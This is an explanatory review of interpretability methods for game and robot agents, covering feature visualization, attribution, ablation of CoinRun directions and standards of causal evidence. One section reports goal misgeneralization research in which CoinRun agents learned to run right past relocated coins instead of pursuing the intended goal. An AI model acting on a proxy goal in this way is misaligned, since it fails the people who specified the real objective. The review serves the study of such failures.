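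If the ascent did fail to start, starting it from real frames that activate the filter would have fixed the problem, and looking at those frames would also have been informative. Dai and colleagues recommend complementing optimization with a search of the training data for the patches that activate a filter most strongly, because optimized images are unlikely to resemble the training data.

### Letting a generator draw the frames

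Rupprecht and colleagues got readable images once they stopped changing pixels directly and instead searched among the frames a generator can produce. Nguyen and colleagues had done the same for image classifiers, but games pose an extra problem because a tiny object can be crucial. An ordinary generator trained on Pong tends to leave out the ball, which covers so few pixels that omitting it hardly affects the generator's error.

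Their generator is a variational autoencoder. One half, the encoder, summarizes a frame as a code of 100 numbers (strictly, a mean and a spread for each), and the other half redraws the frame from the code. It trained on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, in which one action in ten was random. The training minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i(\hat s_i - s_i)^2 + \eta\,\lVert A(\hat s) - A(s)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

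where *s* is the real frame and *ŝ* the redrawn one. The weight *wᵢ* is large for pixels that strongly affect the agent's output, such as those of the ball. The second term compares the agent's outputs *A* on the two frames, and the third keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a random code gives a sensible frame.

To test the generator, the researchers made the agent play from frames the generator had redrawn. In Pong, the agent scored 14, the same as with real frames, but −8 when an ordinary autoencoder redrew them. In Q\*bert, it scored 31 with the generator's frames and 64 with real ones, so the generator still lost something the agent needs in that game.

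With the generator fixed, the search looks for the code *y* that minimizes

$$E(y) = T\big(A(G(y))\big) + \alpha R(y)$$

*G* draws the frame, *R* penalizes unusual codes, and *T* expresses what the researcher wants to find. To find frames in which the agent expects to do badly whatever it does, they set *T* to a smooth version of the highest estimate among the actions, *q*₁ to *qₘ*:

$$T(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

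For two actions with estimates of 1 and 3 and a *β* of 1, this gives 2.76, close to the maximum of 3. Lowering this value yields frames in which even the best action has a low estimate. Other targets yield frames in which one particular action has a high estimate, or in which one action has a very high estimate and another a very low one.

In Seaquest, the frames generated to maximize the value of each action often showed the submarine nearly out of air. This makes sense for "up", since the submarine has to surface for air, but it happened for the other actions too. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that it needed to surface, and when they watched it play, it died mostly from running out of air. Watching the agent gives better evidence than the images, because a generator trained on the play of an agent that keeps running out of air will produce low air gauges for many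 targets. The researchers concede that one could have found the flaw in the 10,000 frames, but reviewing a handful of generated images is much quicker.

The driving experiments have a similar weakness. One agent learned to drive fast while avoiding pedestrians. Frames optimized for braking mostly showed cars and people, but one showed an empty road, which suggested that the agent sometimes brakes for no reason. A second agent trained only among careful pedestrians, who cross at traffic lights or when no car is coming. The researchers generated 16 scenes for which this agent predicted a low return. The scenes contained cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers concluded that the agent didn't treat people as a danger, and when they put it among pedestrians who stare at their phones, it ran them over.

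The prediction was right, but the lack of collisions in the generated scenes is weak evidence for it. Nobody steps in front of the car in the training environment, so the generator may never have learned to draw a near-collision and might have left them out even for an agent that treats them as dangerous. Generating scenes for an agent trained among distracted pedestrians would have made a useful comparison.

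The generator can produce frames that aren't in its training data. In 73% of the samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from those of the nearest training frame. But a new frame isn't necessarily one that the game could produce.

All these targets are outputs of the agent, so the pictures show what the agent expects or prefers rather than what a neuron encodes. To study a neuron instead, one could replace *T* with the negative of its activation and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

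### Memory and time

An Atari agent with four frames of input has no access to anything earlier. The robot-arm networks do, because they contain a layer with a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every time step and carries over to the next. With *oₜ* for the observation and *hₜ* for the hidden state,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\,o_t)$$

The activation of a neuron in the hidden state therefore depends on everything the agent has observed so far. Suppose a neuron follows the rule *hₜ* = 0.9 *hₜ*₋₁ + *cₜ*, where *cₜ* is 1 if a coin is visible and 0 otherwise. A coin in the first frame gives an activation of 1. After ten frames with a coin, the activation is 6.5, and five frames after the coin disappears, it is still 3.8. In a dataset search, that empty frame ranks above the first frame with a coin. Optimizing a single image with the hidden state initially set to zero would produce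 an image of a coin, but it wouldn't show that the activation persists after the coin disappears.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a network with a memory that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network's success rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first frame ten times before it has to move. The image stays the same over those ten steps, but the hidden state changes. Many of the network's channels represent moves that the agent is inclined to make later, and those for moving boxes activate along a box's path to its target. A top example for such a channel is an ordinary picture of a puzzle, which one can't interpret without knowing what the agent did afterwards.

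Some of what an agent needs to remember never appears in an image. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines an agent that sorts objects into four buckets under a hidden rule. Its only feedback is whether the game accepts each move, and no single observation can show which rule the agent has inferred.

Dai and colleagues set the hidden state and joint positions to zero when they optimized images for the policy and the value function. The images therefore show how the network responds with an empty memory, which is a reasonable guide to the start of an attempt but perhaps not to the rest. Most of the images were also hard to interpret.

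Dataset search can deal with memory fairly easily by showing short clips instead of single frames, although nobody knows in advance how long the clips have to be. Input optimization could likewise optimize a sequence of frames, but the frames of a game depend on one another. If the agent jumps, the next frame has to show the character higher up. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished and undated draft by Sharkey and colleagues, adds that an agent can use its surroundings as a memory. An agent that switches on a light will later see the light, so the information reaches it through the room rather than its own neurons. Input optimization can't use gradients to trace that route, because a game program generally has no gradient.

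The group's solution was to train a second network to imitate CoinRun and to connect the agent to it. The procedure amounts to repeating three calculations:

$$o_t = D(e_t), \qquad (h_t,\,u_t) = A(o_t,\,h_{t-1}), \qquad e_{t+1} = E(e_t,\,u_t)$$

The simulator produces the frame *oₜ* from its internal state *eₜ*. The agent *A*, whose weights stay fixed, updates its hidden state and chooses an action *uₜ*, which determines the simulator's next state. Every part is now differentiable, so one can choose any quantity, such as a neuron's activation, and optimize it by adjusting the code that the whole sequence starts from.

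In the accompanying slides, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues show real frames that they used to initialize the simulator. This resembles the combined procedure, but they don't say there that the frames were top examples for any neuron. They optimized sequences for high or low value, for value that rises or falls halfway through, for particular series of actions, and for single neurons in the hidden state.

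Most of those neurons remained hard to interpret, according to the draft. The sequences looked more meaningful when the group optimized for directions that account for much of the variation in the hidden state. This would fit the finding from other networks that a single neuron is often the wrong unit to study. However, the draft has only a placeholder for what those directions encode, and other results are missing too, so its findings are preliminary.

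The simulator also limits what we can learn from the sequences. The group removed the game's backgrounds to make the game easier to imitate, and the simulated game sometimes continues after the agent reaches the coin. An optimizer may exploit such errors; a search for high value could easily find a sequence in which the agent keeps playing beside a coin that should have ended the level. The simulated agent also always takes its most probable action, so the method misses behaviour that occurs only occasionally.

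### Agents that receive numbers

In Lunar Lander, the agent must land a spacecraft between two flags. It receives eight numbers: the spacecraft's position, speed, angle, rate of turn and whether each leg is touching the ground. Dataset search and input optimization both work here, but they return rows of these numbers, and few people can find the theme in nine such rows.

Jiang and colleagues let a program find the theme. It first divides each continuous measurement into four intervals, with the boundaries where the agent's expected reward changes most. For a possible boundary *τ*, it calculates how much the split reduces the variance of the value *V*:

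$$\mathrm{Var}(V) - \left(\frac{n_L}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(V_L) + \frac{n_R}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}(V_R)\right)$$

*L* and *R* stand for the states below and above the boundary, and *n* counts states. Suppose four states, in order of height, have values of 0, 0, 10 and 10, which gives a variance of 25. A boundary in the middle reduces the variance by 25, while a boundary after the first state reduces it by only 8.3. Each interval becomes a concept, such as "descending fast".

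The program then combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and looks for the formula that is true in the states where the neuron is active. If *N* is the set of states in which the neuron's activation is above zero and *C* the set in which the formula is true, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

If a neuron is active in 2,000 states and a formula is true in 2,500, with 1,800 in common, *J* is 1,800 divided by 2,700, or 0.67. There are too many formulas to try them all, so in each round the program keeps the ten best and extends each by one concept, up to a length of five.

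Some of the results are convincing. One Lunar Lander neuron matched "left leg and right leg on the ground" with a *J* of 0.984. In a Blackjack agent, one neuron matched hands worth 17 to 21 (*J* = 0.92), and the agent tended to stop drawing cards when that neuron was active. Unlike a list of top examples, each formula has to fit every recorded state. But it doesn't capture how strongly the neuron responds, so an activation of 0.1 counts as much as one of 8.

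A high score can also mean very little. A formula that is always true would score a *J* of 0.95 for a neuron that is active in 95% of the states. Jiang and colleagues discarded neurons that were active in under 5% of states but mention no upper limit. They read the formula for their best-scoring neuron, with a *J* of 0.999, as a detector of high energy, meaning great height or speed. But the formula is also true whenever the right leg is off the ground and the horizontal speed is between −0.34 and 0.48. A lander hovering almost motionless just above the ground meets that condition, so the neuron may do little more than register that the craft hasn't landed.

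The scores fell steadily as the networks became wider, and the researchers chose a small network for their examples partly because its neurons matched best. Wider networks probably spread each concept over more neurons. The researchers tested their explanations by changing the agent's input. When they moved the lander from the right of the pad to the left, one neuron switched off and the agent fired a different engine. This confirms that the neuron tracks position, but other neurons could have caused the change of engine.

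Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, use a related method that accounts for how strongly a neuron activates. OthelloGPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, without reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to each neuron in one layer, and for 913 of the 2,048 neurons the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. More than half of the neurons therefore had no simple description in terms of the game's rules.

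### Work from 2025 and 2026

Searches of arXiv found no study from 2025 or 2026 that optimizes inputs for neurons inside a game, planning or robot agent. They also found none from those years that starts the optimization from top examples, though such work may have been published elsewhere, as may studies of the first kind. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper that also studies CoinRun, uses heat maps and redrawn frames instead.

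Dataset search has fared better, mainly in robotics. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from rewards, but they resemble game agents in acting step by step and learning from a narrow range of recorded experience. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes earlier work as naming a sparse dictionary's directions from their top examples.

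The narrow dataset causes the same problem as the coin beside the wall. In the models that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines, every direction that a sparse dictionary finds ties objects to their positions during training. If a direction activates for a bowl on the left of the table, one has to move the bowl to find out whether the direction represents the bowl or its position, because neither top examples nor a stronger activation can separate the two.

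*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reverses the usual order of the search, which also helps with the problem of time. It first finds key moments in the robot's movement without looking at activations, groups similar moments into events, and then ranks the directions by how they relate to each event. Defining the events first makes people less likely to invent a theme. But the method will probably miss a direction that responds to something with no visible effect on the movement.

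*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) avoids searching inputs because robot data are scarce and expensive. When a neuron in these models fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the network's running total. The paper translates that list into the words it makes more probable, such as "fast" or "up" for some neurons. This translation describes a neuron by what it passes on to later layers, whereas dataset search and input optimization describe it by what activates it.

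## Does knowing what activates a neuron tell us what the agent does with it?

Knowing what activates a neuron only partly tells us what the agent does with it. Dataset search and input optimization use the neuron's activation but none of the weights after it. If we replaced the weights in the later layers of the CoinRun network with random numbers, the agent could no longer play, but a search through the same recorded frames would return the same top examples for the coin direction, and input optimization would produce the same images.

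Researchers can measure this gap in language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a direction that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance but makes words about war more likely. The direction seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which we couldn't have guessed from its top examples or its effect alone.

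To test descriptions of such directions, the researchers turned up one direction while the model wrote, did the same with two others, and asked a second language model which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of directions in Gemma 2, descriptions written from top examples led to the right set 49.2% of the time, so top examples do contain some information about a direction's effect. Descriptions written from the words that a direction promotes did better, at 56.5%. Top examples were better for predicting which sentences activate a neuron, with 85.6% against 71.2% for neurons in Llama 3.1. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best descriptions.

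### From the neuron to the output

The CoinRun team used attribution to connect their directions to the agent's outputs. Attribution divides an output among the activations that produced it. Let *A(x)* be the activations of a hidden layer for the frame *x*, and let *F* be everything the network computes after that layer. The value function is then *V(x) = F(A(x))*.

The simplest attribution method multiplies each activation by the gradient of *F*, but this fails when an effect levels off. Suppose the value function is 0.5 when a coin detector's activation is 0, rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, and stops rising at 0.9. At an activation of 4, the gradient is zero because a slightly higher activation doesn't change the value. The detector therefore gets an attribution of zero, although it raised the value from 0.5 to 0.9.

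Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path. The original method usually starts from a black image and moves in a straight line to the real one. The CoinRun team applied it to the hidden layer instead, raising all the activations together from zero to their actual values:

$$g(x) = A(x)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

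Here *α* is the fraction of the path covered so far, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In the example, the gradient is 0.2 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so it averages 0.1. Multiplying by 4 gives the whole rise of 0.4. In practice the team averaged the gradient at ten points, from *α* = 0.1 to *α* = 1.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the value for this frame and the value when the layer is silent:

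$$\sum_i g_i(x) = V(x) - F(0)$$

Each entry belongs to one channel at one position. A positive entry raises the agent's estimated chance of reaching the coin, and a negative entry lowers it. After grouping the channels into directions, the team show one frame in which the ten largest entries make up more than 80% of the total, ignoring signs.

Coins usually had positive attribution and enemies negative, as one would expect. But in the same frame, the buzzsaw direction had positive attribution at one position and negative attribution right next to it. The team's best guess is that the cause lies in things that always appear together. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view, a network can divide those points between coin and wall in many ways:

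| What the frame shows | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and long wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Long wall only | +1 | −1 |

Both networks do equally well in training, where the coin and the wall always appear together. In network B the wall has negative attribution, but this doesn't mean that walls are bad for the agent. The explanation is reasonable, but the team didn't test it. They also have no good explanation for the frame in which the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw, where most directions had a lot of both positive and negative attribution.

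### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Attribution describes a network as it is. The team also changed the network and had the agent play, which is a stronger test of whether the agent uses a direction. For this test they chose the directions for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left, which they had found by factorizing attributions.

To remove a direction *v*, they built the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

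where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. Multiplying a list of activations by *P* deletes the part that lies along *v*. With two channels and *v* = (1, 3), for instance, the activations (2, 6) become (0, 0), because they lie entirely along *v*. The activations (10, 0) become (9, −3), so the edit also slightly disturbs patches that activate only one of the two channels. The team multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by *P* and left the rest of the network alone. Since each real direction consisted almost entirely of one channel, this was nearly the same as cutting that channel's connections to the next layer.

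Each network then played 10,000 levels. The team counted the levels it failed and sorted them by what the character had hit:

| Network and game | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
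| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the number of levels lost to buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276 and hardly changed the other kinds of failure. Removing the enemy direction left buzzsaw failures at 0.36%, so the increase after the buzzsaw edit wasn't a general result of damaging the layer. Buzzsaws activate the buzzsaw direction and the agent relies on it to avoid them, which is good evidence for the label "buzzsaw" that the team had taken from top examples.

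The enemy edit was less clean. Levels lost to enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97, far too large an increase to be chance. The team notes that enemies can change direction, so some of them may have turned round before the collision. The test also counts only failures, so it could miss other uses of the buzzsaw direction. If that direction also helps the agent choose a quick route over platforms, for example, losing it might slow the agent down without killing it.

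The last row of the table shows how much buzzsaw detection the edit left intact. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them. Invisible buzzsaws therefore added 31.83 percentage points of failures, and the edit added 12.39, or about 39% as many. The team tried repeating the edit, but couldn't remove more than about 50% of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws without harming other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which they didn't identify, so the label is right about this direction but the direction isn't the network's only buzzsaw detector.

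Backup detectors can also make attribution and ablation disagree. Suppose two detectors each output 1 for a buzzsaw, and the value falls from 0.9 in proportion to their sum until it reaches 0.5 at a sum of 1, then stays there. With both detectors active, integrated gradients gives each an attribution of −0.2. But ablating one has no effect, because the other alone keeps the value at 0.5. So an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the neuron was inactive, and neither does a nearly black optimized image, as the robot-arm filter showed.

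### The agent that ran past the coin

The team didn't report removing the coin direction. Removing it might have made little difference on ordinary levels, because an agent that always runs right will reach the coin anyway.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of the newer version of CoinRun, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end. They then moved the coin to random places that the character could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The group also tested the 2020 network in the modified game, and it behaved the same way. Dataset search had labelled one of that network's directions "coin", and the direction usually had positive attribution, but the agent mostly ignored coins once they were moved.

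*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication. Such agents still collect many coins by accident, because the coin is often in their way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This could be because the coin slightly influences the agent's actions, but the paper suggests a simpler explanation, that the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

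Langosco and colleagues then examined the value function separately from the policy, comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In another experiment, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although in the run they show, the value function peaked just before the wall.

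The policy and the value function therefore depend on different things. Langosco and colleagues infer that the policy learned "move right" and the value function learned "move to the wall". They acknowledge that other descriptions may fit the behaviour, but the wall experiment counts against the idea that the policy aims for the wall.

This also limits what we can conclude from the 2020 attributions, which mostly explain the value function. After training, the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions, so if a coin raises the estimate, we still don't know whether the coin affects the character's movement. The buzzsaw edit is more convincing because the team measured how the agent played.

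The 2021 group also applied the 2020 team's attribution tools to the modified game. The coin generally no longer had positive attribution. In one complete run, the value rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than when the coin did. The group thought it plausible that the value function also reacts to the coin, but one run isn't enough to tell.

One of the 2020 researchers pointed out that the coin's attribution could drop for two reasons. Attribution is an activation multiplied by an average gradient. In the modified game, the coin might activate its direction less, or the later layers might give that direction less weight. He guessed that both happen. Measuring the activation and the gradient separately on the new frames would test this.

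He also warned against concluding from the new top examples that a direction is mainly about coins, because coins can fill the list even when they add very little to the activation. For example, if a certain colour of ground adds 3 to a direction's activation and a coin adds 0.2, then among hundreds of frames with that ground, those with a coin would reach 3.2 and take all the top places. All nine displayed patches would contain a coin, although the coin contributes only 6% of the activation. He suggested this possibility without measuring it for those directions, but it would be easy to measure by deleting the coin from each frame and seeing how far the activation falls.

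Even if the network detects relocated coins, that information may never reach the layers that choose an action. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) investigated this indirectly with similar CoinRun agents in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a second policy to decide when an expert should take over. When this policy received the game frame, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the activations from the agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, and tended to do so near ledges.

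The evidence isn't enough to support Trinh and colleagues' suggestion that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. Many of the coins in the second policy's training levels were on ledges, so calling for help at ledges worked well even without information about coins. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to detect coins from the same activations. Even if the classifier failed, an earlier layer might still encode information about coins that later layers don't use.

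Changing the training levels makes agents go for the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect them anywhere. This fits the example of networks A and B, because training can favour the coin over the wall only if the two are sometimes apart.

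### Evidence for a role

Several papers from 2026 try to set out what evidence a claim about a neuron's role needs. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim, each needing stronger evidence than the last. In CoinRun, "this direction activates when a buzzsaw is in view" is a claim about association, and top examples can support it. "Removing the direction makes the agent hit more buzzsaws" is a claim about an intervention, and the edit supports it for ordinary levels. "The character would have survived this particular jump if the direction had been active" is a claim about a counterfactual. Testing this would require replaying the same moment with the direction switched on and the same random choices of action.

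By this standard, a label that correctly predicts when a neuron activates doesn't confirm that the neuron has a causal role. Joshi and colleagues add that automatic scores for such labels can be high even for random structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result, in which sparse dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Shi and colleagues grade claims on six levels, from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. The upper levels require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

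An intervention can still leave the neuron's role unclear. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a component changes behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the component does. In one of their examples, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits, so its effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. In language models, later layers can partly compensate for a removed component, making it look less important than it is.

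The buzzsaw edit shows that the direction affects the agent's behavior. Later layers might use the direction to detect a buzzsaw, to detect any danger at that position, or to trigger a jump, and removing it would increase collisions in all three cases. Adding the direction to an empty patch of the frame could help distinguish these possibilities. If it triggers a jump, the character should jump wherever we add it, whereas if it marks a dangerous position, the response should depend on where that position is.

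Researchers call this kind of test steering. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* describes it as holding a direction's activation at a large value while the model runs. In the forum post *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, adding the same number to one channel at every position completely redirected the agent to other targets. Strongly negative activations in that network mark the regions of interest, and these activations become much more positive as the agent collects things, so a search for the highest activations would probably have returned places the agent had no reason to visit. Steering shares a weakness with input optimization, though, because activations far above any that occur in play may have effects that never occur in play.

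Interventions need controls as much as optimized images do. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes five checks on claims that a small set of neurons has a special role. One is to compare the effect of changing those neurons with the effect of changing the same number of random neurons in the same layers. Another is to search for neurons outside the set whose activations correlate above 0.7 with those inside it. Both would be easy to run on the CoinRun network. Layer 2b has only 32 channels, so one could remove each in turn and count the collisions. The channels that correlate with the buzzsaw direction would be the obvious place to look for detectors that the edit missed.
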